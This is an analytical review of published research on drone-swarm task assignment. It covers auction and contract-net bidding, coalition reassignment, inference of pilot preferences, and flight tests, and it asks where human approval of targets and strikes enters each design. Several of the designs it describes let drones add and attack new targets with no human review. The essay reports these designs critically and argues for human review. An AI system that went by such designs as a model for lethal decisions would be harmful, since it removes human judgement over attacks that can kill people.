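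A drone that stops too early may miss a higher bid from another drone or a target that has become valid. Ten correct runs out of ten are encouraging, but at the usual 95 per cent confidence level they are still compatible with a failure rate of about one in four. Lü and colleagues expect that worse conditions would need a higher $\eta$. At any setting, a radio failure longer than the wait could produce a wrong assignment.

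Strike authorisation would fit into this consensus step with few changes. The drones could mark a target as valid for attack only if one of them had examined it and a person had then set $a_j$ to 1. Neighbouring drones could pass the approval through the swarm as they now pass the marks. The attack auction would have to wait for someone to receive and look at the pictures, which would take far longer than waiting for late messages. The published design has no approval term, although that doesn't show how an operational swarm would work.

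### Auctions in 2025 and 2026

Military interest in the method continues. Zhao Yingfan, Ma Yuedong and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Task Planning Method for Unmanned Swarm Based on Auction Mechanism*, use an auction to gather a large mixed swarm in an area and then assign its tasks. Most of the team works at the North Automatic Control Technology Institute in Taiyuan, and a fund for early research on military equipment paid for the work. They report total revenue 18.64 per cent higher than with a genetic algorithm and cuckoo search, another population-based method. Revenue depends on the points planners attach to each task, so higher revenue doesn't mean the swarm completed proportionally more tasks.

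Some researchers work on both military and civilian problems. Yang, Zhang and colleagues designed a multi-round auction to group the resources of an air-defence system in *Research on Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Coalition Formation Method Based on Auction Algorithm* (2024). Yang, Zhang and Wu then applied an auction to forest firefighting in *Auction-Based Algorithm for the Forest Firefighting Coalition Formation Problem* (2025), which lists military operations among other possible uses. Xu Ke, whose 2018 work had drones flying from a military base, later led a paper on surveying disaster areas, *Multi-UAV task assignment for post-disaster rescue based on an improved auction algorithm* (2024). In that paper's method, each drone first calculates its own best sequence of tasks and uses it as its opening bid.

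*Task allocation algorithm for large-scale unmanned aerial vehicle group monitoring* (Feng, 2026) describes a method for civilian monitoring that reduces radio traffic by forming subgroups of suitable drones. The method completed the allocation in 3.9 seconds and used 99.8 per cent of the available resources. Using nearly all resources is good for a fixed set of tasks, but it may leave few drones free when a new task comes up.

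He, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Combinatorial Auction Algorithm (FCAA) for Multi-Task Collaborative Scheduling*, reverse the roles for emergency rescue and logistics, so that tasks bid for drones and each drone has a price. If two rescue sites both need the only drone with a thermal camera, its price rises until a different combination of drones becomes the better option for one site. A task can bid for a whole combination at once, so that it doesn't win a camera drone without the transport drone that has to follow it. In simulation, the method found a workable schedule in more than 88 per cent of small cases and 98 per cent of cases with more tasks.

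He and colleagues also let people adjust the value of each candidate combination based on practical experience. A rescue coordinator who knows that a certain light drone struggles in mountain winds could mark down every combination that includes it before the bidding starts. The same adjustment in a strike auction would let an officer influence the matching without deciding on any single drone, but it would not let the officer veto an attack.

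## Reassignment when targets appear or drones are lost

A plan that a commander approves before take-off covers the drones and targets known at that moment. Once the swarm is in the air, the enemy may shoot down a drone or switch on a previously undetected radar, and the software has to change the plan. Some changes only send a different drone to a target the commander has already approved, while others add a target the commander has never seen.

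### What triggers a change

In the design by Qin and colleagues, whose swarm scouts and attacks in subgroups, reassignment starts when a scout finds an unknown target or when a drone can no longer do its tasks. They rate a drone's condition from 0 (destroyed) to 1. When the rating falls to a minimum the designer sets, the drone's remaining tasks go back up for bidding. *A Two-Stage Distributed Task Assignment Algorithm Based on Contract Net Protocol*, which covers only reconnaissance, also reassigns tasks when a target moves or its time window changes.

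A target may move after someone has approved a strike on it. If a missile launcher drives from a field into a village, its entry on the target list stays the same, but the reasons for approving the strike may no longer hold.

A broken radio link is harder to interpret than a crash, because a silent drone may still be flying towards its target. Its neighbours risk sending a second drone to the same target if they replace it, or leaving the target unattacked if they wait. Liu and Zhang use version numbers to stop their rescue drones from acting on outdated messages, and an "emergency pool" to keep tasks from being overlooked when the network splits.

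A failed attack can lead to reassignment only if the design checks the result, as Peng, Liu and colleagues' does by comparing images. In Qin and colleagues' model, the work at a target ends with the attack, so a target that survives doesn't return to the bidding.

### Partial and full reassignment

In full reassignment, the software discards the plan and assigns all unfinished tasks again. Partial reassignment reopens only the tasks affected by the new target or lost drone. In one test of the two-stage algorithm, six drones are photographing 20 targets when the enemy hits one of the drones. Thirteen targets are still unfinished, including three on the damaged drone's route. Two of the five surviving drones take over these three targets, and the other three keep their routes.

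Most authors prefer partial reassignment because it is faster. *A distributed task reassignment method in dynamic environment for multi-UAV system* (Yang Mi, Bi Wenhao and colleagues, 2021) reports that its partial method finds a conflict-free plan with less computing time and fewer messages. The plan may be worse, however, because a better one might require reassigning drones that the event didn't affect. *Partial Replanning for Decentralized Dynamic Task Allocation* (2018) extends the bundle algorithm so that a team can trade speed against coordination when new tasks appear.

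A partial reassignment can also spread to other targets. If a drone drops one target from its route, it may reach a later one before that target's time window opens. The two-stage algorithm then reassigns the later target as well. *A Hybrid Method to Solve the Multi-UAV Dynamic Task Assignment Problem* limits the spread by first looking for an idle drone near a new task. If there is none, the closest drones each release some of the tasks that are farthest away and add least to the total score, then bid again.

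Partial reassignment would also make the new plan easier for a person to review. In the test with 13 unfinished targets, a reviewer would have to check three changed entries instead of all 13, if the software marked the changes.

### Two targets that nobody had listed

Qin and colleagues simulate 11 drones over a 5 by 5 kilometre area. One drone leads the whole swarm, and the other ten form two groups. Each group has two scouts, two attack drones and a leader that can do both jobs. The swarm starts with six known targets, and each needs reconnaissance and then an attack.

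The method is an extended contract net with two levels of bidding. When a scout finds a new target, it reports to its group leader, which announces the target to the other group. The members of each group bid for the reconnaissance and the attack, and the group with the highest combined bid gets the target. A drone calculates its bid for a task as

$$B = h\,R\,e^{-\lambda\frac{t-t_s}{t_e-t}} - \frac{F L}{h}.$$

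$R$ is the maximum value of the task, and $t$ is the time at which the drone would start it. The time window opens at $t_s$ and closes at $t_e$. $L$ is the length of the flight, $F$ is the fuel used per metre, and $h$ is an estimate of the drone's condition after it has passed any threats. The constant $\lambda$, set to 0.9, determines how fast the value falls with delay. Drone 4, for example, can reach the first target just as the window opens, after a flight of 3,486 metres at 0.01 points per metre. With no threats on the route, it bids 100 − 34.86 = 65.14 for the reconnaissance.

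Every reconnaissance is worth at most 100 points and every attack 150, so the designers had fixed the value of any new target before the swarm found it.

In the test, drone 5 discovers target 8 at 109.1 seconds. Drone 4 starts to examine it more closely at 155.8 seconds, and drone 6 attacks it at 175.8 seconds. Drone 8 discovers target 7 at 237.9 seconds and starts to examine it more closely at 271.0 seconds, and drone 3 attacks it at 291.0 seconds. The attacks begin 67 and 53 seconds after discovery.

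The attack on target 8 has the highest winning bid in the plan, at 135 points. No attack on a target from the original list exceeds 80. The bid is so high because drone 6 has just attacked a nearby target and needs to fly only about 750 metres further. The score makes target 8 look like the swarm's best opportunity, but it contains no information about what target 8 is.

The model also skips classification. Qin and colleagues count a target as discovered and confirmed once it lies inside a scout's detection area, which extends 500 metres. This works in the simulation because the map contains two targets and no buses or tractors that could be mistaken for them. A real swarm would need a person or a program to distinguish targets from other vehicles.

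The group leader, which is a drone, then adds the object to the tasks up for bidding. The bidding assigns the reconnaissance and the attack together, before the reconnaissance begins. No reconnaissance result can cancel the attack, as in Lü and colleagues' auctions, and the drones do not wait for human input at any step.

### When a scout fails

In a separate test, drone 5 fails at 97.5 seconds, 20 seconds before it is due to examine target 2 and with target 6 still to examine later. Its own group gets the first chance to replace it. Drone 4 takes target 2 with a bid of 31, but it then has two tasks, the most any drone may hold. The group leader's bid for target 6 is negative because its route crosses several threats, so drone 8 from the other group takes that target with a bid of 53.

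The two reconnaissance tasks now earn 84 points instead of 121, but both start on schedule. The target list and the drones that carry out the attacks stay the same. A commander who had approved the original plan would probably have little reason to object.

Qin and colleagues test new targets and drone failure separately, so they don't show how the two would interact. If both had happened in one run, drone 5 would have failed about 12 seconds before it could discover target 8. Drone 8 would already have had two tasks and could not have examined target 7.

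*Dynamic real-time multi-UAV cooperative mission planning method under multiple constraints* (2025) combines new tasks and the loss of a drone in one scenario, with four drones and 18 tasks in an area of 2.5 by 2.5 kilometres. Three new tasks appear before drone 1 is destroyed at 40 seconds, and two more appear afterwards. Drone 4 takes over drone 1's two remaining tasks, while drones 2 and 3 share the five new ones.

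### Coalitions that drones join and leave

The drones in Jiang and colleagues' method form a coalition for each task instead of bidding. Wu and colleagues recommend coalitions for changing battlefields because drones can combine in different ways as the tasks require.

A drone's payoff is the difference that it makes to its coalition. Suppose drones A and B together earn 16 points at target X, while A alone would earn 10. B's payoff is then 6. If B would add 8 points to the coalition at target Y, it moves there, and the swarm's total rises by 2. In symbols, drone $i$ leaves coalition $c$ for coalition $d$ if

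$$R(d \cup \{i\}) - R(d) \;>\; R(c) - R(c \setminus \{i\}),$$

where $R$ is the payoff of a whole coalition. The left side is what the new coalition gains, and the right side is what the old one loses.

Every move raises the total, and the number of possible plans is finite, so the moves must eventually stop. The result is a Nash equilibrium, a plan in which no drone can do better by moving alone. A stricter rule, common in earlier work, allows a move only if no other member of either coalition loses by it. Jiang and colleagues reject that rule because it blocks many useful moves and tends to leave the swarm with a poor plan.

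A coalition's payoff rises when its drones carry the resources the task needs, and falls with energy use, waiting time and surplus resources. Because surplus lowers the payoff, some drones may do best to join no coalition, and these form a reserve. In the main simulation, with 12 drones and three tasks, three drones are left over.

When a drone fails, the software first works out where the other drones are, how fast they are flying and which tasks are complete. If all members of a coalition are healthy and have reached their task, the software leaves that coalition alone. The remaining drones start from the old plan, without the failed drone, and move between coalitions under the same rule until no move helps. Jiang and colleagues test three failures:

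| Failure | Response | Effect on the total payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Drone 12 at the start | Drone 2, from the reserve, takes its place at task 3 | 3.4% gain |
| Drone 9 after 8 seconds | Drone 6 moves from task 2 to task 3 | 2.8% gain |
| Drone 7 after 15 seconds | No drone moves | None |

After the last failure, the time limits and the energy used in flying make any move worse than leaving task 2 with two drones. In all three cases, the method reached the same total as a check of every possible plan.

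The failure of drone 9 shows that a swap can involve a choice between targets. Moving drone 6 raises the payoff at task 3 by 52 per cent and lowers it at task 2 by 24 per cent. A commander who considered task 2 the main purpose of the mission might have refused the swap. A planner can influence such choices beforehand through the formula's weights for how important each resource is to each task, but when the drone fails, the software makes the swap without human approval.

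This design fixes the set of tasks before launch, so it cannot assign drones to a target found later. Jiang and colleagues leave changing environments for later work. They also assume that the drones can always communicate directly, which is a strong assumption for a swarm that has just come under attack.

Yang, Ni and colleagues (2026) leave the operator out because, they write, frequent failures in large swarms make it difficult for an operator to assign and adjust each aircraft's target directly. Their patent, *Cluster distributed dynamic target distribution method based on preference alliance game*, comes from the same university and lists Jiang Bin among the inventors. In their method, each drone sends its neighbours the gain it would get from changing target. It changes only if its gain is larger than every neighbour's, which keeps neighbouring drones from all switching to fill the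 same gap.

### Replacing a drone or adding a target

When Jiang and colleagues' swarm replaces a broken drone without asking a person, it changes the matching variables $x_{ij}$ but leaves the target list $L$ as it was, so it would be unfair to criticise them as if they had let the swarm choose a new target. Adding a target makes $L$ longer, and someone or something must then decide what the object is, what it is worth and whether the swarm may attack it. The tests with a failed scout and with two sudden targets use the same bidding procedure, but the human decisions it replaces are very different in each.

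The patent's argument supports automating swaps much better than it supports automating the addition of targets. A swarm of several hundred drones may need a new matching every few seconds if drones fail often. But failures don't create new targets, so a person could leave all the swaps to software and still decide whether to add each target.

As with trades in a contract net, some swaps would still need approval, for instance if the replacement would arrive when a road near the target is busier. A designer could allow automatic swaps only between drones of the same type, and only if they don't take a drone from another approved target. Replacing drone 12 with a drone from the reserve might meet these conditions, but transferring drone 6 would not.

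Adding a target can also push out one that is already in the plan. *A Dynamic Task Scheduling Method for Multiple UAVs* (Zhang, Liu and Wu, 2022) describes a method that lets drones trade tasks when an emergency comes up during disaster relief. Its hybrid contract net includes a replacement contract, under which a drone presumably gives up a planned task for a more urgent one. In a strike, a person who reviewed only the new target would not see that the swarm would no longer attack a target that a commander wanted attacked.

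In the two-stage algorithm, early-warning aircraft or ships outside the swarm report new targets. In one test, an aircraft reports three new targets at 1,300 seconds, and the time window for one of them opens 200 seconds later. The aircraft's crew could examine the objects before reporting them, although the paper doesn't say whether they do. A mistake would also do less harm here, because these drones only take pictures.

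### Computing time and review time

Qin and colleagues compare the time their method needs for a complete assignment with that of a central ant colony algorithm. Both ran on an ordinary personal computer:

| Drones | Targets | Contract net | Ant colony |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 1.66 s | 41.5 s |
| 250 | 10 | 1.98 s | 112.5 s |
| 150 | 15 | 2.03 s | 88.2 s |
| 150 | 25 | 5.30 s | 179.0 s |

The contract net slows down as targets are added, but hardly at all as drones are added. Jiang and colleagues report that reassigning tasks after a failure took 0.03 seconds on average in a much smaller problem.

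None of these papers measures how long a person would need to review a change. If a person took 30 seconds to look at a picture and decide, the review would last about 1,000 times as long as Jiang and colleagues' calculation and 6 to 18 times as long as the calculations in the table. Cutting the computing time from two seconds to 0.03 would then shorten the whole process only from 32 seconds to about 30, so faster algorithms help most when nobody reviews the result.

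Human review need not delay the attack, because the drones need time to reach the target. In Qin and colleagues' test, 47 seconds passed between the discovery of target 8 and the start of the closer look, and 33 seconds for target 7. A person could use this time to decide whether the object belongs on the list, as long as the first picture was clear enough and the radio link worked.

Judging the results of the closer look would be harder. The attack on each new target begins 20 seconds after the reconnaissance begins, compared with 25 seconds for targets on the original list. This leaves less time to examine an object that nobody has approved.

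The attack window stays open for another 25 seconds, but under the bidding formula the attack quickly loses value. A 30-second review that began with the reconnaissance would delay the attack until 10 seconds into the window, cutting its maximum value from 150 points to 82. After another 10 seconds, only 4 points would be left. A pause for human judgement lowers the value just as any other delay does, unless the designer opens the attack window later.

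*Assessing Operator Strategies for Adjusting Replan Alerts in Controlling Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* describes an earlier experiment in which more frequent prompts to consider a new plan increased operators' workload and lowered the system's performance. When the researchers then let operators adjust the rate of the prompts, most did.

The time needed for human review is a good reason to ask people about fewer changes, but they should still review new targets. Suppose a swarm of 250 drones loses ten aircraft and finds two new targets within five minutes. At 30 seconds each, reviewing all 12 changes would take six minutes, longer than the period in which they happened. Reviewing only the two new targets would take one minute.

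## Designs in which a pilot or commander chooses

A pilot may not have time to review every change during a mission. In *A multi/single-objective transform-based approach for combat task re-assignment*, Zhang Jiandong, Ji Longmeng and colleagues (2024) propose asking the pilot once, before the mission, and letting the software reuse the answer. They call the pilot the main decision-maker and the assignment system an aid that offers a range of plans, so that the pilot can use experience to choose among them. Five of the six authors are at Northwestern Polytechnical University, and the sixth, Guo Yan, is at a military representative office of the PLA Air Force's equipment department in Shenyang.

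### Fourteen plans for one pilot

In the test case, six friendly combat aircraft have to intercept ten attackers. A pilot who can compare plans for a formation of six might not be able to do so for a large swarm of sixty.

The program writes each plan as a string of ten aircraft numbers, one for each attacker, such as 1-5-3-3-5-6-6-4-6-4. A particle-swarm search reduces the roughly 60 million possible strings to 14 candidates, each of which trades one kind of threat against another.

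Spatial threat combines the altitude, angle, speed and distance of the attackers relative to the aircraft sent against them. Effectiveness threat compares how capable the two types of aircraft are. The algorithm is designed to keep both low. The pilot sees only the combined figure, so the designers decide how much weight altitude gets relative to speed.

When the pilot picks a plan, the software looks for weights $k_1$ and $k_2$, adding up to 1, that would give this plan the lowest total

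$$k_1 \times \text{spatial threat} + k_2 \times \text{effectiveness threat}.$$

Zhang Jiandong and colleagues work through three possible choices. Their scale rates threat from 0 for the lowest of the 14 candidates to 1 for the highest.

| Pick | Spatial threat | Effectiveness threat | Inferred weights (spatial / effectiveness) | Aircraft without a target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.009 | 0.923 | 0.77 / 0.23 | 2 |
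| B | 0.343 | 0.462 | 0.51 / 0.49 | None |
| C | 0.652 | 0.154 | 0.40 / 0.60 | 6 |

To check the method, the researchers ran a single-objective search with each pair of weights, and it returned the chosen plan every time. This confirms little beyond the arithmetic, since they had calculated the weights to make that plan come out best. No pilots took part, and the researchers chose the three plans themselves, so the test doesn't show whether the weights would match what a pilot wants later in the mission.

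### Picks that no weights can reproduce

For some picks, no suitable weights exist. Suppose the software offers only these three plans:

| Plan | Spatial threat | Effectiveness threat | Total at 0.6 / 0.4 | Total at 0.5 / 0.5 | Total at 0.4 / 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.1 | 0.9 | **0.42** | **0.50** | 0.58 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| R | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.58 | **0.50** | **0.42** |

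Plan Q never has the lowest total, whatever the weights, but a pilot could sensibly pick it because it avoids a very high threat of either kind.

If each plan is a point on a chart, with spatial threat on the horizontal axis and effectiveness threat on the vertical axis, all points with the same weighted total lie on a straight line. The weights set the line's slope, and lines closer to the lower left corner have lower totals. Q lies above the line from P to R, so P or R has a lower total than Q whatever the weights.

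Zhang Jiandong and colleagues express this as a condition. Let $m$ be the spatial threat and $n$ the effectiveness threat of three plans, numbered from left to right. Weights that favour plan 2 over both neighbours exist only if

$$\frac{n_1-n_2}{m_2-m_1} > \frac{n_2-n_3}{m_3-m_2}.$$

The left side is the reduction in effectiveness threat per unit of spatial threat added from plan 1 to plan 2. The right side is the same rate from plan 2 to plan 3. For P, Q and R, the rates are 0.75 and 1.25, so Q fails the test.

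If the pilot picks a plan that has no weights, the software uses those of the nearest plan on the chart that has them. For Q, the nearest is P, at a distance of 0.5, while R is 0.64 away. P has the lowest total only when spatial threat gets at least half the weight, so the software would treat a pilot who wanted a compromise as one who cares more about spatial threat. With 14 plans, the nearest substitute would usually be closer and the error smaller.

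Zhang Jiandong and colleagues acknowledge that a weighted sum misses some valuable plans whatever the weights, and suggest looking for other ways to combine the objectives. They also write that their conversion loses none of the decision-maker's preference, but this can be true only when some set of weights would reproduce the decision-maker's pick.

### Aircraft 5 drops out

In the main test, aircraft 5 develops a fault and leaves the fight. In all three plans it was due to intercept attackers 2 and 5. The software reassigns them through a contract net that also allows swaps, using the weights from the pilot's earlier pick:

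| Earlier pick | What changes | Spatial threat | Effectiveness threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Aircraft 2 takes attackers 2 and 5 | 0.086 | 0.923 |
| B | Aircraft 2 takes attackers 2 and 5 and passes attacker 7 to aircraft 6 | 0.214 | 0.692 |
| C | Aircraft 2 takes attacker 2 and passes attacker 6 to aircraft 6; aircraft 1 takes attacker 5 | 0.591 | 0.385 |

The reassignment takes less than half a second, and the software doesn't ask the pilot anything further.

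The pilot's earlier pick affects the result. Under the weights from pick A, the new plan for A has a total threat of 0.279, compared with 0.324 for the B plan and 0.544 for the C plan. The B and C plans also do best under their own weights. Every plan assigns an aircraft to each of the ten attackers, so the pilot's preference changes only which aircraft is assigned to which attacker.

The weights are also less certain than their two decimal places suggest, because each pick fits a range of weights. Suppose the pilot who picked C would really give spatial threat a weight of 0.47, where the software inferred 0.40. C would still come first among the three original plans, with 0.388 against 0.406 for B. After the loss of aircraft 5, however, the plan made for B would beat the one made for C, by 0.467 to 0.482, and the two plans send different aircraft against attackers 5, 7 and 10. A program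 could detect such cases by trying all the weights that fit the pick, and ask the pilot whenever they led to different plans.

### A preference with the wrong label

In their discussion of the results, Zhang Jiandong and colleagues write that a pilot who picks plan A prefers combat effectiveness, while one who picks plan C puts the spatial situation first, but their tables show the opposite. Plan A gives spatial threat a weight of 0.77, and it has the lowest spatial threat and the highest effectiveness threat of the three plans, both before and after the loss.

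The simplest explanation is that the prose swaps the two names, but the formulas allow another. As printed, they give effectiveness its maximum value of 1 when the friendly aircraft is at least one and a half times as capable as the attacker. That would make effectiveness a measure of advantage, not threat, and a column heading in the table of weights labels it as an advantage. Plan A would then be strong on effectiveness, as the prose describes it, but the algorithm would be minimising a value that a pilot wants to be high.

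The altitude formula has a similar problem. It rates an attacker more than 5 kilometres below as the greatest threat and one 5 kilometres above as the smallest, although pilots usually regard height as an advantage. These may all be errors in the printed text that never affected the program. If the same mix-up appeared in a cockpit, a pilot who picked A because it was labelled as favouring effectiveness would give the software the opposite preference, which it would then use for every reassignment.

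### Where surveys of crewed-uncrewed teaming place the person

In crewed-uncrewed teaming, a crewed aircraft works with drones and often directs them, but the pilot doesn't necessarily assign the targets. Liu Wanjun, Fu Yusong and Weng Xingwei (2012), at the PLA's Air Force Engineering University, use particle swarm optimization to assign each drone one or two targets. Their abstract describes a matrix of risks and returns but doesn't mention any choice by the pilot. Xu, Pan and Wu (2018), in *Analysis on manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative operation in antisubmarine warfare*, make the crewed aircraft the command aircraft because it can detect submarines at long range. The drones watch a wide area and can carry precision weapons.

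In *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle intelligent cooperation* (2024), Lv Jinhu, Ran Maopeng and colleagues distinguish three kinds of team by how much the drones decide. The drones may only support the crewed aircraft, make decisions with its help, or decide for themselves and work with it as equals. In a team of equals, the pilot could fly a whole mission without approving any assignments.

Several people may also make parts of the decision at different times. Lv Jinhu and colleagues describe one model in which a command centre draws up the operation, a ground station plans the drones' mission in advance, and the crewed aircraft controls the search and attack once the team arrives. If the target list comes from the command centre, the pilot may be able to choose only from targets that others have already selected.

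Lv Jinhu and colleagues outline a system for planning during the flight with the person "on the loop", which generally means people supervise software that can act without them. One layer of software coordinates the drones' tasks, another communicates with the pilot, and another adjusts how much control the drones' own systems have. The coordinating layer would presumably assign targets. The pilot could influence the assignments through the interface, but the researchers don't specify which ones need the pilot's reply.

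A design by Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020) separates the pilot, who manages the crewed aircraft, from a commander, who plans for both the aircraft and the drones. The software's level of autonomy varies with the workload of both people. It probably rises when they are busiest, which could be when a drone is lost or a target suddenly appears. The software would then make the most decisions during the most eventful part of the mission.

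Lv Jinhu and colleagues find very little research on how teams should handle unexpected events, though such events are common and can greatly reduce a team's performance. They expect artificial intelligence to do much of this work. They give people a strong role in understanding the situation because drones still interpret it poorly, but they also write that relying on human direction rarely works well in a fast-changing battle.

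Zhang Honghong, Li Wenhua and colleagues (2024), in *Manned/unmanned aerial vehicle cooperative combat system*, rank teams on five levels. Two parts of their scale bear on who decides:

| Level | Role of the crewed aircraft | Abilities of the drones |
|---|---|---|
| I | Exchanges data with the drones through a ground station | Follow a fixed control scheme |
| II | Receives the drones' data directly | Cope with uncertainty, diagnose faults and reconfigure themselves |
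| III | Controls the drones' payloads | Make decisions and replan as the task changes |
| IV | Controls the drones' flight | Cooperate with other aircraft and systems |
| V | Controls launch and recovery | Learn by themselves and organise themselves as a swarm |

The crew's control and the drones' independence increase together on this scale. At level III, for example, a pilot controls the payload of a drone that can replan its own task. If the pilot wants it to watch one target and its software selects another, the scale has no rule for which instruction takes priority. It also has no entry for approving a target or a strike. In a separate table, Zhang Honghong and colleagues compare central, distributed and hybrid assignment algorithms by speed, robustness and solution quality, again without recording what the person decides.

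An explainer on the Chinese news site Huanqiu describes one arrangement, "limited control", more explicitly. A station in the rear flies the drone, while a crewed aircraft can task the drone's sensors and control its weapons once authorised. A person at the station could therefore hand over weapon control without choosing the target.

### Limited intervention

Some researchers try to let the pilot influence the drones' decisions without being consulted on each one. *Human/unmanned-aerial-vehicle team collaborative decision-making with limited intervention* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) describes a team in which a crewed aircraft leads a group of drones. The drones make their own decisions, and the pilot intervenes using one of three strategies, depending on the conditions and the level of the decision.

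The drones' program chooses actions using a fuzzy cognitive map, a network of concepts that each have a number for how strongly they apply. A link between two concepts has a positive weight if the first strengthens the second and a negative weight if it weakens it. For example, "strong enemy radar" might raise "danger", and "danger" might lower "attack now". The program repeatedly updates the numbers until they settle, then acts on the result. A leader could in principle correct a number, override the final decision on a single action, or change a link, which may affect many later actions.

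Chen and colleagues report that, in simulation, limited intervention reduced the leader's workload and kept the decisions effective and feasible. Their abstract doesn't mention any situation in which a drone has to stop and ask. The three strategies concern what the leader can do, and a right to intervene is much weaker than a requirement that the software ask. When the pilot is too busy to respond, drones that must ask before attacking a new target don't attack, whereas the attack goes ahead if the pilot only has the option to intervene.

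Chen's group published two further papers on limited intervention in 2016, and Zhong, Yao and colleagues applied human factors engineering to intervention in 2018. Even so, Liu, Wei and colleagues write in *Research on MAV-UAV cooperative air combat maneuver decision* (2023) that most research on drone air combat assumes full autonomy and that work on limited supervision from a crewed aircraft is rare. Most of that team is at the Air Force Engineering University.

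Other researchers try to make the division of control adjustable. *Design method of organizational structure for MAVs and UAVs heterogeneous team*, from Northwestern Polytechnical University, accounts for interaction delays when organising a team with adjustable autonomy. A single level of autonomy is still a coarse setting, because a drone could have much more autonomy in choosing routes than in choosing targets.

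Hao, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Centered UAV–MAV Teaming in Adversarial Scenarios via Target-Aware Intention Prediction*, want to reduce the need for detailed communication. They aim for a "tacit understanding" between drones and crewed aircraft, in which software predicts intentions towards targets. Such predictions would let drones act on a choice the pilot has not yet expressed, whereas Zhang Jiandong and colleagues infer the pilot's preference from an explicit choice between plans. If the prediction is wrong, the pilot may find out only when a drone turns towards the wrong target.

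### Operators who could change the objective function

In an American experiment at MIT, Clare, Cummings and colleagues (2012) let operators change the planner's priorities during a simulated mission, as reported in *Operator Objective Function Guidance for a Real-Time Unmanned Vehicle Scheduling Algorithm*. The vehicles divided tasks using the consensus-based bundle algorithm, a distributed auction that the operators influenced by changing those priorities.

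Thirty participants each supervised four vehicles, one of which was armed. Only one participant had military experience. Each person flew two 20-minute missions over an area with ten moving targets. The planner could give priority to covering the area, carrying out the operator's search tasks, tracking targets, destroying hostile targets or saving fuel. Ten participants could select any combination of these five aims, ten could select only one at a time, and ten had a fixed formula.

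For four of the aims, a selected item had a weight of 1 and an unselected item had a weight of 0.05. For destroying hostile targets, an unselected item had a weight of 0, so that the software would not plan an attack without the operator's permission. The operator also had to identify every target and approve every weapon launch, which the software could not do. When the software found a plan at least 5 per cent better than the current one, it alerted the operator, who could accept, reject or modify it. The operator could not assign a task directly to a particular vehicle.

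Being able to change the priorities made no significant difference to the area searched, the targets found and tracked, or the hostile targets destroyed. But operators who could combine aims answered questions about the mission more accurately than the other groups and rated their own performance and confidence highest. They changed the settings 12.4 times on average, while those who could select only one aim changed them 28.3 times.

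In one mission, the orders changed every five minutes. For the first ten minutes, they prohibited destroying any hostile target. Three people did so anyway, all from the group that could select only one aim at a time. The two safeguards, having to select that aim and then approve a launch, did not prevent the mistake. With ten people in each group, the difference might be partly chance, but Clare and colleagues suspect that the frequent switching made errors more likely.

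The safeguards in the MIT system still gave its operators far more control than the pilot has in Zhang Jiandong and colleagues' method. The MIT operators' preference guided the planner, but people decided separately what each target was and whether to fire. Zhang Jiandong and colleagues' method has no separate step for permission, and the formation begins its mission as soon as the pilot picks a plan.

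### Does one choice decide every later target?

A pilot who chooses among 14 plans makes a real decision. The choice changes how the software responds to the loss of aircraft 5, and the response fits the pilot's priorities better than a standard formula would. Commanders routinely give subordinates priorities and leave them to work out the details, and a commander would still seem to have a part in an action that a subordinate carries out under such an instruction.

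The MIT results offer some support for setting the priorities only once. Operators with a fixed formula performed about as well on the mission measures as those who could adjust it. A pilot in an air battle would be even busier than the study's participants. In the case of aircraft 5, the pilot would be asked only which friendly aircraft should meet an attacker already on the list, and waiting for an answer could leave two attackers without an interceptor.

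But a pilot can prefer a plan for reasons that neither threat figure measures. The pilot might choose A to keep aircraft 2 in reserve, or because a less experienced colleague is flying that aircraft. In either case, the software would infer a strong preference for low spatial threat. After the loss, it would send aircraft 2 against two attackers, which is what the pilot had wanted to avoid.

Clare and colleagues describe an experiment by Forest and colleagues in which people did bring such unrecorded reasons to their choice. Six participants planned missions with instructions to seek high target value and a short mission time. The best plans by those two measures came from an interface that did not let participants change the formula. But the participants had also considered risk and distance, using their own views of how much risk was acceptable, which suggests that the two measures did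 not cover everything they wanted.

Circumstances can also change a preference. In the MIT mission with changing orders, the instruction in the first minute was to search without destroying anything, and by the fifteenth minute it was to destroy all hostile targets. A preference that matched the first order would have been wrong for the last one. Losing an aircraft might similarly make a pilot more cautious with the five that remain.

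A pilot's choice before the mission can therefore reasonably count as a decision about the matching, as long as the aims stay the same and the new plan doesn't depend on small errors in the weights. That is harder to argue when new targets appear. *Human-Machine Fusion Intelligent Decision-Making* (2025) divides decisions into human-led, machine-led and collaborative. Zhang Jiandong and colleagues' system is human-led when the pilot picks a plan and machine-led when the system reassigns targets.

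The paper tests only the loss of an aircraft, but it also lists the discovery of a new enemy target as a reason to reassign. If an eleventh aircraft appeared on the radar, the weights of 0.77 and 0.23 would help determine which interceptor to send against it, but not whether it was an attacker or an airliner.

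## What flight tests and displayed systems show

The 14 plans offered to the pilot existed only on a computer, like nearly all the assignments in the published designs. Chinese teams have also flown real swarms, some with 200 aircraft. In the flights they have described in most detail, the software assigned aircraft to places in a formation, not to targets.

### Twenty-one drones and one commander

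The fullest accounts come from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). *Coordinated flight control of miniature fixed-wing UAV swarms* (Wang Xiangke, Shen Lincheng and colleagues, 2019) and *Mission Oriented Miniature Fixed-wing UAV Swarms* (Liu Zhihong, Wang Xiangke and colleagues, 2019) report tests with up to 21 small fixed-wing drones. One commander in a converted vehicle plotted routes, monitored the aircraft and sent high-level commands.

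In the largest flight, the drones formed three groups, each with two leaders and five followers. The leaders flew paths through waypoints. The followers usually had no fixed places. When the formation changed, they received the new pattern, and the software assigned each one a place. With five followers and five places, this matching problem has only 120 possible pairings, so even a small onboard computer could check them all.

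The basic model maximises a total score, but here the software minimises the longest move that any follower has to make relative to its leader. This makes sense because the formation is complete only when the last drone arrives. Suppose drone A is already in place 1 and 40 metres from place 2, while drone B is 40 metres from place 1 and 70 from place 2. Leaving A where it is and sending B to place 2 gives the shortest total, 70 metres. The software would instead send A to place 2 and B to place 1, so that each moves 40 metres.

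A poor match between drones and formation positions adds a few seconds of flying, and no commander needs to approve the match. Liu Zhihong and colleagues found that the average position error stayed at around 10 metres as they increased the number of drones from 3 to 21. That is good evidence that the formation flying scales, but target assignment depends on other software.

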